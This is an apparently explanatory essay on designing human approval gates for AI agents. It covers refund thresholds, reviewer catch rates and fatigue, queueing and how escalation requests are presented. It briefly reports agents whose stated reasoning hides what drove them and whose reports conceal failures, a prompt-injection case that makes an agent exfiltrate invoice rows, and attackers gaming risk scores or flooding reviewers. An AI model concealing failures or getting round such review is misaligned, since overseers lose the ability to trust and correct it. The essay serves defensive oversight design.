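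Chance may explain some of the 12% drop in interval cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes the numbers of interval cancers in the two groups as comparable. The better-supported conclusion is that radiologists did far less reading without missing more cancers.

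PXDX and the Swedish system both used software to sort cases for doctors, but in Sweden a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, and the software determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The researchers then followed the women long enough to count the cancers missed in both groups. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI-supported group had both.

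The retailer's gate is less cautious than the Swedish procedure because nobody reads the 9,400 refunds it allows each day. MASAI supports giving risky cases a second reader, but not leaving low-scoring cases unread.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when the reviewer stops some errors. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The oversight requirement then gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected, and someone to blame when those algorithms fail.

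One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges, when sentencing offenders, to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

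Police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and deploy such a system bear more responsibility than the officers.

Whether weak review is better than none depends on what would have happened without it. If the retailer would have run the agent anyway, a reviewer who stops 15 of 20 harmful refunds prevents 15 losses. But suppose the managers let the agent handle refunds above $100 only because a person would check them, and would otherwise have left those refunds to experienced staff. Then the five harmful refunds that get through result from the decision to rely on review, and should be weighed against the mistakes the staff would have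 made.

Green accepts that oversight might improve, for example if people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to spot the bad predictions. He adds that even perfect checking would not justify a system with an unjust purpose.

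Green doesn't propose removing the reviewer. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that its use is appropriate and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. MASAI fits the evidence part of this proposal, because it tested radiologists and software together and counted the errors. It is a counterexample to the idea that human review of algorithms always fails, but it doesn't weaken Green's demand that supporters of human review prove it works.

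### What carries over to AI agents

The low-prevalence effect probably carries over, at least in part, to the review of agents' actions. Most of the experiments used images, while an agent's reviewer usually reads text. The finding that people leave part of an image unsearched may therefore not apply to a one-line command, but it could apply to a long file change or a customer's case history. The shift in how much evidence people demand doesn't depend on images, and harmful actions are rare in an agent's queue too.

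The findings on repetition look useful for coding agents, which may ask the user to approve the same kind of command many times in a session. Remembering an earlier answer would spare the user most of those prompts. Firefox could do this fairly safely because it tied each exception to one site and one certificate, but an approval for all Python commands has no such limit.

Override rates from hospitals transfer less well. A doctor who overrides a drug alert is defending their own prescription for a patient they know, while a reviewer who approves a refund is accepting an agent's proposal, often about a customer they have never dealt with. A drug alert also appears only when the software has found a specific conflict, whereas the retailer's gate sends every refund between $100 and $1,000 to a reviewer, whether or not anything looks wrong. In that respect the refund queue resembles mammography,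 where radiologists check everyone who is screened and nearly everyone is healthy.

Mammography also differs from agent review in that tumours don't adapt to the screening procedure. A fraudster who learns that refunds under $100 go through without human review can ask for $95, and someone who writes a prompt injection can word it so that the resulting action gets a low risk score. A routing system that performs well on last year's refunds may therefore do worse once people start trying to get around it.

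The retailer may also find it harder to learn what its reviewers missed. The retailer will discover some bad refunds later, when the accounts don't balance or a returned parcel turns out to be empty. But if an agent emails a customer's order history to a stranger, the customer may never find out.

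## Setting the threshold for escalation

The retailer's $100 threshold is a guess. Whether a request is worth a reviewer's time depends on how likely it is to be harmful, what each kind of mistake costs, and how often the reviewer catches harmful requests. With rough estimates of these, the retailer can calculate which requests to allow, escalate or refuse.

### The expected cost of allow, ask and deny

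The table uses one large refund as an example and gives invented values for everything except the probability of harm, which differs from request to request. The loss is higher than the agent's $1,000 limit because it includes the cost of an investigation and of the further claims that a successful fraud encourages.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| p | Probability that the refund is harmful | Varies |
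| L | Loss if a harmful refund runs | $2,000 |
| B | Value lost if a good refund is refused | $50 |
| c | Cost of one review, including the customer's wait | $4 |
| d | Reviewer's catch rate | 90% |
| f | Share of good refunds the reviewer wrongly rejects | 2% |

An allowed refund costs the retailer L if it is harmful. A refused refund costs B if it was good. A review costs c every time. The retailer also loses L if the refund is harmful and the reviewer misses it, and B if the refund is good and the reviewer rejects it. The expected costs are therefore:

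```text
Allow:  pL
Deny:   (1 − p)B
Ask:    c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB
```

Asking is cheaper than allowing when the third line is smaller than the first. Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both leaves c + (1 − p)fB < pdL, and collecting the terms with p gives c + fB < p(dL + fB). The same steps work for asking and denying. The results are two thresholds:

```text
Ask beats allow when  p > (c + fB) / (dL + fB)
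Ask beats deny when   p < ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − d)L + (1 − f)B)
```

The retailer should allow refunds below the first threshold, refuse those above the second, and escalate those in between.

### What a weak reviewer does to the band

With a 90% catch rate, the lower threshold is 5/1,801, or about 0.28%, and the upper one is 45/249, or about 18%. A reviewer should see any refund whose risk lies between those figures.

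If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful refunds, the rate at which the paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped dangerous commands, the band shrinks to between about 1.8% and 2.5%. The table shows the expected cost of each choice at five levels of risk.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Deny | Ask, 90% catch rate | Ask, 13.6% catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | $2.00 | $49.95 | $5.20 | $6.73 |
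| 1% | $20.00 | $49.50 | $6.99 | $22.27 |
| 2% | $40.00 | $49.00 | $8.98 | $39.54 |
| 4% | $80.00 | $48.00 | $12.96 | $74.08 |
| 30% | $600.00 | $35.00 | $64.70 | $523.10 |

Few requests are worth escalating to a weak reviewer. A 2% risk falls within the narrow band where escalation is worthwhile, but asking the weak reviewer saves only 46 cents over allowing the refund. At 4%, the share of harmful requests in the retailer's queue, the good reviewer cuts the expected cost from $48 to about $13, but refusing every request would cost the retailer less than sending them to the weak reviewer.

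Without a reviewer, the retailer should switch from allowing to refusing at B/(L + B), or about 2.4%. The escalation band surrounds that point and disappears when the catch rate falls to f + c/B + c/L, which is 10.2% with these costs. A reviewer who rejects 2% of requests at random has a catch rate equal to f, so no request is worth sending to them, however little the review costs.

Improving the reviewer widens the band again. With the retailer's costs and the rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, switching from the conventional prompt to the fuller display would widen it from about 0.9–3.7% to about 0.7–7.5%, assuming the longer decisions don't make reviews cost more. The fuller display also leads to more wrong refusals, but they are worth accepting here because a harmful refund costs 40 times as much as refusing a good one.

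The retailer may not know L, since nobody has a reliable figure for harms such as a leaked customer list. The retailer can still try several values and see whether the decision changes. Raising L from $2,000 to $20,000 moves the good reviewer's band to about 0.03–2.2%, so a request with a 1% risk should go to that reviewer at either value.

### The reject option

The use of expected loss to choose between answering and referring a case comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters. Researchers call this a reject option, where "reject" means that the machine gives no answer. A rejected character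 therefore corresponds to an escalated refund, not a refused one.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a yes-or-no decision. If a mistake costs 1 and a referral costs c, the machine should refer any case where the probability of "yes" is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the machine decides alone when that probability is below 20% or above 80%. The retailer's two thresholds reduce to the same rule when L and B both equal 1 and the reviewer is perfect. The retailer's referral band is much closer to zero because its two kinds of mistake have very different costs.

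A case may also deserve referral because it is novel. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novel cases, which resemble nothing in the training data, from ambiguous ones, where similar examples have had different outcomes. A risk model can give a novel request a low score simply because it was not trained on similar requests. If the retailer starts selling gift cards, it should send the first gift card refunds to a reviewer whatever their score.

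Chow's rule includes the cost of a referral but not the chance that the person is wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) similarly assumes, for language models, a fixed labour cost for each escalation and no loss from human error. Under these assumptions, a model should escalate when its confidence falls below 1 − c/L, where c is the labour cost and L is the loss from a wrong action. For the retailer, this threshold is 99.8%.

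*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) covers a helper that can be wrong, in this case a stronger model that takes over the task. If the helper is right with probability q, the first model should hand over at the end of its work when its confidence is below q − c/L. With the retailer's costs and a helper that is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 89.8%. Both this formula and the retailer's account for how often the helper is wrong, but they differ because the stronger model gives a new answer, while a refund reviewer only approves or rejects the agent's proposal.

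### Whether the gate can trust its risk estimate

The calculation's most important assumption is that p is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of refunds with an estimated risk of 1% turn out to be harmful. Suppose the retailer's software estimates a risk of 0.2% for a group of refunds when the true risk is 1%. The gate allows them at an expected cost of $20 each, although the good reviewer would have reduced that to about $7.

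Language models' confidence in their own work is often poorly calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents that had finished a task how likely they were to have succeeded. In the largest gap it reports, an agent based on Google's Gemini predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded in 22% of cases. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to improve calibration but didn't remove the overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search, which return noisy evidence, also make agents overconfident.

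DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined how such estimates affect decisions to escalate. They asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as which loan applications a lender approved and which hotel guests cancelled. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating. In one version, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for that type of case, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 100% for two other models, which would therefore usually escalate even when the stated accuracy was perfect.

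When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some toxic comments. A retailer that checks calibration should therefore check each kind of refund separately.

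Telling a model about the costs helped in some conditions. When a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option 65% of the time without cost information, and 87% with that information and more reasoning. Training a smaller model to write out the calculation raised its score to nearly 100%. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic, which the retailer's policy engine can do anyway, but finding a reliable p is harder.

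A common measure of calibration sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a score can do well on this measure without being informative. If the retailer gives every refund a risk of 0.5%, its base rate, the score is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to review one refund rather than another.

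An uncalibrated score may still rank requests usefully. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high but still helped to separate successes from failures. To turn such scores into probabilities, the retailer has to compare them with the outcomes of past refunds. That is difficult near the lower threshold. If the true risk were 0.28%, 1,000 refunds would contain about three harmful ones on average, but anything from none to six would be unsurprising. The retailer would need many thousands of refunds with known outcomes to distinguish 0.28% from 0.2%.

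*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. Another way to deal with imperfect scores is to test thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation. It trains a second model to predict whether the first has judged a post correctly, then picks the threshold using cases left out of the training. It bases the cost of human review on the time spent and the reviewers' hourly pay. But it counts every escalated mistake as caught, so a team whose reviewers miss some mistakes should include its own catch rate in the calculation.

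### When reviewers differ, run out of time or get tired

The calculation also assumes a constant catch rate, but a reviewer may be good at spotting altered receipts and bad at recognising stolen accounts. Learning to defer, a method Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), accounts for such differences. Their model learned from a decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. When both passed on the same share of cases, it was more accurate than a model that deferred based only on its own uncertainty. The retailer could apply the idea by estimating d and f for each kind of refund. It might then escalate a doubtful receipt but refuse a refund to an account with signs of theft, even if both had the same risk.

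If more requests fall inside the band than the staff can read, the retailer should prioritize those where a review saves the most money compared with the better of allow and deny. With the good reviewer, a review saves about $4 on a refund with a 0.5% risk, $39 at 2.4% and $8 at 15%. When the costs are the same, reviews therefore save the most on requests where allow and deny are about equally good, rather than on those with the highest risk.

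*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that accounts for the cost of errors, differences between reviewers and limits on their time together. One model estimates the risk of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. The second model needs only one analyst's past decision per case, which is closer to the records a company would have. A solver then assigns each batch of cases within each analyst's capacity. In tests on bank account applications, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average.

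Those tests used nine simulated analysts and simulated applications based on real ones. Alves and colleagues made the system divide the cases about equally among the nine analysts and the fraud model. The result therefore shows a benefit from choosing the right analyst for each case, but not how many cases a company should escalate.

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst's hundredth case gets the same attention as the first. FALCON, the system introduced in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), instead decides who gets the next case based on the case itself and how many cases a person has already handled. In the simulation, people improve during a short warm-up and then become less accurate, and only the cases they handle tire them. FALCON was more accurate than four other methods on four image datasets, but on three of them it led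 the next-best method by less than 1.5 points on a 100-point summary score.

Zhang and colleagues assumed the shape of the decline and simulated the experts. They also ran a test with a curve from an older study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cancers caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If the retailer's reviewers tired at the same rate, its band would shrink from about 0.3–9.2% at the start of a shift to about 0.4–6.2% after 100 requests. A refund with an 8% risk would be worth reviewing at the start of the shift, but after 100 requests the retailer should refuse it unless a rested reviewer is available.

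### A simulation of asking too often

Escalating more requests can also lower the catch rate for all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The penalty was 1 unit for asking about a safe action, 5 for allowing one that needed approval and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked.

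Turan chose a 50-to-1 ratio, which counts wrongly allowing an action as 50 times as bad as asking unnecessarily. At that ratio, a gate that can only allow or ask should ask whenever the chance that an action belongs in the last group exceeds about 2%. A language model scored the risk of the less clear-cut actions, and the policy with the lowest loss was to escalate almost everything. A lower ratio would have led to fewer escalations.

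The labels were open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement between the three roles was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that. Disputed labels are less of a problem for refunds, because the retailer can often establish later whether it owed the money. Turan excludes cases such as bank fraud from the argument for the same reason.

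The simulation then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the rate reaches that minimum at the 65th. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Capacity | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
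|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured, and calls the finding a modelling result that should motivate a study with people. The simulation shows that asking reviewers about every action can be less safe than asking about only some, if they tire in roughly this way. The retailer can't learn from it whether its own staff tire after 25 requests or 250, or whether a short break restores them.

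The failure rates are high partly because Turan's gate is designed only to allow or ask, so any action it withholds from a tired reviewer runs. A gate that could also refuse would be able to block the riskiest actions and save the reviewer's attention for the rest, though it would also stop some legitimate work. Anyone who can generate requests could also exhaust reviewers by flooding them, which is another reason to limit how many requests reach them.

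### Thresholds in practice

Few organisations have a calibrated p for every action, so their gates rely on something easier to observe, most simply an amount of money. This works because L rises with the amount even when p stays the same. Suppose 4% of requests are harmful and a harmful refund costs the retailer exactly what it pays out. With a 90% catch rate, asking becomes cheaper than allowing at about $138, so the $100 threshold is roughly right. With a 13.6% catch rate, asking becomes cheaper only at about $912, and the retailer should refuse requests above about $1,245.

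The same costs don't justify the retailer's rule against refunds above $1,000. With the good reviewer, refusing a $1,000 refund is the cheapest choice only if the risk exceeds about 30%. The rule may still make sense because it limits the loss from any single refund even if the risk estimate and the catch rate are both wrong.

Other gates sort actions by type. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read data without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external messages. The tiered AWS guideline the retailer used is more permissive, so a change of delivery address could need approval under AGENTSEC04-BP02 but only a notice under the tiered guideline. Tiers are easy to write as rules, but someone still has to weigh the burden of a review against the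 possible harm when assigning an action to a tier.

AWS also recommends adding facts about the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. It advises against leaving the classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker could write text that makes a dangerous request look safe. A model may contribute a score, but fixed rules should check it. AWS recommends reviewing the workflow's records for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjusting the tiers accordingly.

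Model confidence is a third option, often combined with the other two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates if the estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. Because any one condition triggers escalation, an overconfident agent still needs approval to exceed its spending limit. But one broad condition can fill the review queue, as the condition on irreversible actions would with the retailer's refunds.

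A gate can also count refusals and send the session to a person for review after several, because each refusal raises the probability that something is wrong. Suppose an attacker has taken control of the agent in one session in 1,000, and the engine refuses 20% of the calls in those sessions but only 1% in normal ones. If the engine refuses the first call, the probability of an attack rises from 0.1% to about 2%. After two refusals in a row it is 29%, and after three it is 89%.

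Those figures are valid only if each refusal is separate evidence. An agent that misunderstands a rule may send the same harmless call three times, and the second and third refusals add almost no evidence. The retailer should count repeated refusals of the same call as one, or it will interrupt reviewers whenever the agent gets stuck.

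## Routing escalations and presenting them to reviewers

If the retailer escalates 5% of its 10,000 daily refunds and each review takes three minutes, the reviews will take 25 hours a day. A reviewer who has six hours a day after breaks and other duties can handle 120 requests. The retailer therefore needs five reviewers, and reviews will fill 83% of their available time.

### Why waiting times climb

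The unused 17% looks like waste, but waits grow quickly without it. For one reviewer, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

```text
Average wait = s × u / (1 − u)
```

Here, s is the average length of a review and u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others.

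Requests wait longer when a reviewer has less spare time, because a backlog can only be cleared in spare time. If ten extra requests arrive at once, bringing 30 minutes of work, a reviewer who is 80% busy has 12 spare minutes an hour and catches up in two and a half hours. A reviewer who is 95% busy has three spare minutes an hour and needs ten hours.

The table applies the formula to three-minute reviews. The last column uses its extension to several reviewers, known as Erlang C.

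| Time filled by reviews | Wait with one reviewer | Wait with five sharing a queue |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3 min | 0.2 min |
| 80% | 12 min | 1.7 min |
| 83% | 15 min | 2.2 min |
| 90% | 27 min | 4.6 min |
| 95% | 57 min | 10.5 min |
| 99% | 297 min | 58.5 min |

Sharing one queue helps because no reviewer sits idle while requests wait for a colleague. Even so, the retailer has little spare capacity. If one reviewer is ill, the other four have 24 hours between them for 25 hours of work, so 20 requests are left at the end of the day. If reviews take three and a half minutes instead of three, the average wait with all five reviewers rises from about two minutes to about 23.

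AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue to see when reviews are piling up. Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading less of each request, so a short queue doesn't prove that they are reviewing carefully.

Coding agents can create far more approval requests than refunds do. Wang and colleagues note that a single task in Claude Code, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once and each asks one question an hour that takes a minute to answer. The company would need 500 people answering continuously. Anthropic has reported that letting Claude Code run commands inside a sandbox without asking permission cut its prompts by 84%. The same cut would reduce the number of people needed from 500 to 80.

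### Choosing the reviewer

For a coding agent or personal assistant, the obvious reviewer is the user, who knows what they asked for but also wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goal and judge the agent's safety at the same time. In the retailer's case, the user is the customer, who would approve every refund.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from an approval and removing targets that reward volume. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has a reason to approve refunds quickly, even though the money goes to someone else.

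Some requests need a specialist. A fraud analyst may recognise a stolen account that other staff would miss, but a separate specialist queue loses the advantage of having all reviewers share one queue. If one of the five reviewers handles a fifth of the requests as a specialist, those customers will wait an average of 15 minutes instead of two.

AWS suggests that a company might require several reviewers for the riskiest actions. Two people who each catch 75% of harmful refunds would together catch 94% if their misses were unrelated. The real figure is likely to be lower, because a well-forged receipt can fool both and a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may just agree. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer. If 50 of the 500 daily requests needed a second review, the average wait would rise to about six minutes.

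### When nobody answers

Each request needs a deadline and a default action for when the deadline passes. There are four main options:

| Default | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Honest customers lose refunds because the team is short of staff |
| Keep waiting | The agent stalls, and an approval may arrive after the facts have changed |
| Pass to a deputy | The deputy may be just as busy or may not know the work |
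| Allow | An attacker can flood the queue or send requests at night |

AWS recommends passing overdue requests to a second reviewer or a manager, or applying a safe default, usually blocking the action. A backup reviewer helps only if they add time or knowledge. If the backup is one of the same five reviewers, the request only moves to a different place in the same queue.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval after a timeout only for low-risk changes, and sends riskier ones to a backup approver. These are changes to the agent itself, such as a small edit to its instructions, and automated tests check them before any person sees them. Refund requests have no equivalent test. If an action is safe to run without an answer, the retailer could probably have allowed it from the start and notified staff.

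If no reviewer responds to a request for a large refund, refusing it is cheaper than approving it at the queue's average risk of 4%, given the costs used earlier to set the threshold. The retailer might pass the request to a deputy after 20 minutes and refuse the agent's call after another 20. It should then open a case for staff to handle the next day, so that the customer doesn't lose the claim because no one responded in time.

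### What the agent does in the meantime

The simplest design pauses the agent while a reviewer decides. AWS describes a workflow that issues a token and stops. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with the answer, and the workflow resumes. If the reviewer doesn't answer before a timer runs out, the workflow follows a different branch.

Pausing for approval can waste a lot of time on long tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. under an automated reviewer and produced three proposed code changes. If the agent had needed a person's approval at 10.15 p.m. and couldn't do other work in the meantime, it would have spent the night waiting.

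An agent can instead continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The refund agent could prepare a returns label, but it shouldn't tell the customer that the money is on its way. Developers have to keep the wait separate from the agent's main process. AWS's AgentCore, for example, ends the session after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the agent from answering health checks.

Facts can change while a request is in the queue, so the gate should run its rules again when the approval arrives. It should also check that the call still matches the one the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact tool, item and recipient, and require another check if the arguments change. Rule 3 does this for the order number and amount.

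### What a request should show

As in the courier case, a request can look harmless when the reviewer sees only the last step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but a hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw rows into `report.csv` and ask to send that file. The user allowed the tool and the recipient, so the reviewer also needs to know where the file's contents came from and what the user originally permitted.

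A request for the retailer's reviewers might look like this:

```text
Action:      issue_refund, order 60417, $400.00
Paid to:     the card used for the purchase
Effect:      refunds on this order rise from $0 to $400
             (price paid: $400)
Undo:        rarely possible after payment
Sources:     price and order date: order database
             "arrived broken": customer's email, unconfirmed
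Rule:        Rule 3, refunds above $100 need approval
Answer by:   14:40, otherwise the call is refused
```

The program around the agent should fill in these lines from its own records, because a summary by the model could leave out the detail that matters. The effect line would show that a refund is the second for the same order. The sources line separates facts the retailer has confirmed from claims by the person asking for money. The rule line shows why the request was escalated, so the reviewer knows what to check. A refund escalated only for its size needs a different check from an email escalated because the agent had just read an outsider's document.

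The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much such details can help. They tested four versions, ranging from the conventional prompt to the fullest display, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
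| User's restrictions and a full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the action's effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganised them, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for malicious requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised version than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The reorganised version saved about five seconds per decision. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either display.

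The most complete display stated what would happen without calling it a violation and linked each claim to the recorded events that supported it. Hossain and colleagues also want missing records to appear as gaps. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied entirely on its statements would get no warning of the rest.

Many products show reviewers less than this. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of production systems, ChatGPT's Actions feature asked for permission with almost no context, and Claude Code showed the raw command by default. The most informative displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after an edit, were for file changes and plans. Approvals of single commands were more common and usually showed only one line of text.

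### Whether to include the agent's reasons

AWS advises companies to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, along with the proposed action, the data behind it and its likely consequences. Reviewers can sometimes find a mistake in the reasoning. For example, if the agent's reason for a refund is that "the manager approved it", and the only source is the customer's email, the reviewer has good reason to refuse.

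An agent's explanation of a proposed action is weak evidence for approving it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning didn't reflect what drove their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. A hidden instruction that leads an agent to pay a false claim can also contain a convincing justification for the payment. Even an honest agent will report a customer's story as fact if it believes the story.

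For this reason, in Hossain and colleagues' design, the software that supplies the evidence never relies on the agent's account of its own actions. The retailer could still make the agent's reasons available, but reviewers should see the records and note a preliminary decision before reading those reasons. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer.

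### Single actions, batches and plans

Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined request approval for one command or tool call at a time. This gives the reviewer an exact action to judge, but it can hide a pattern. For example, twelve refunds of $110 to the same card may each look reasonable alone but look like fraud when shown together.

A batch shows the reviewer related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then presenting all its changes as a comparison. This suits code on a separate branch, where nothing takes effect until someone accepts it. With refunds, the retailer would have to hold the payments until the review. The reviewer should also be able to refuse one refund without refusing the whole batch, because otherwise a single click could approve a bad refund along with 11 good ones.

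Plan approval comes earlier, when changes are easier to make, and users reject plans much more often than single commands. But a plan only describes what the agent expects to do. "Find the order, check the damage and refund the customer" doesn't specify the amount or the card, and the agent may learn something partway through that changes what it does. The plan therefore limits the agent only if the policy engine enforces it, for example by blocking tools and recipients that aren't in the plan.

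The methods can be combined. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan, confirmation of irreversible or unusual steps, and a way to pause the agent or take over. It also recommends drafts and trial runs where possible, so that the reviewer can inspect something concrete before any harm can occur.

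*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computations with coding agents. Users can turn off confirmation for routine commands, but the most important step, submitting a computation, still requires their approval. The retailer could likewise always require approval for any email that sends customer data outside the company.

### Which answers to offer

If a prompt offers only "allow" and "refuse", the reviewer has to answer the same question repeatedly. Many products therefore add "always allow", which Wang and colleagues found to be the most common way of reducing prompts. Each time a user chooses it, the agent can do more without asking, and few products help users narrow those permissions again. The paper's main text mentions only two that do, Cursor's administrator policy and an agent called OpenClaw, although its appendix adds that users can edit Claude Code's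 settings.

AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource. Companies should be able to review and revoke these approvals, and should either exclude high-risk actions or ask for confirmation again at set intervals. "Always run this project's tests" meets that standard, but "Always refund this customer" doesn't, because someone could take over the customer's account.

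Standing answers save effort only if people are willing to commit to them. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask". Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the rules didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

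LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit an action before approving it. A reviewer could reduce a $400 refund to $40 when only one part is broken. The policy engine has to check the edited call again, or a typo that turns $400 into $4,000 could bypass Rule 2.

Giving a reason for a refusal is useful when the agent can correct the problem, for instance by asking for a photograph of the damage. But if a stranger may be influencing the agent, a specific reason could help that person get around the check. An explanation such as "The receipt's date is in the wrong format" would help a forger do better next time, so the retailer should keep it in its own records and send the agent only a general refusal.

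### Evidence for slowing, resting and informing reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction, such as making reviewers answer a question about the evidence before a risky approval. This advice comes from other fields and hasn't been tested on reviewers of AI agents. Related measures have had discouraging results. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't fix the low-prevalence effect in image searches, and the extra clicks Firefox required stopped few users who had already decided to continue.

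Typed confirmation, where the reviewer enters the amount or the name of the item to be deleted, requires more attention than a click. It might prevent someone from approving the wrong request by accident, but a reviewer can copy "$400" correctly without checking whether the customer is owed it. Adding a 30-second delay to every refund review would produce the 23-minute average wait described earlier, so the retailer should reserve delays for a small number of dangerous actions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

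Breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts are also proposals. One reason to try them is that catch rates fall during long sessions. Another is that fewer kinds of requests are worth escalating to a tired reviewer. But neither reason establishes how long a break should be or how often people should rotate. An extra half-hour break for each of the five reviewers would raise the share of their time filled by reviews from 83% to 91%, and the average wait to about five minutes.

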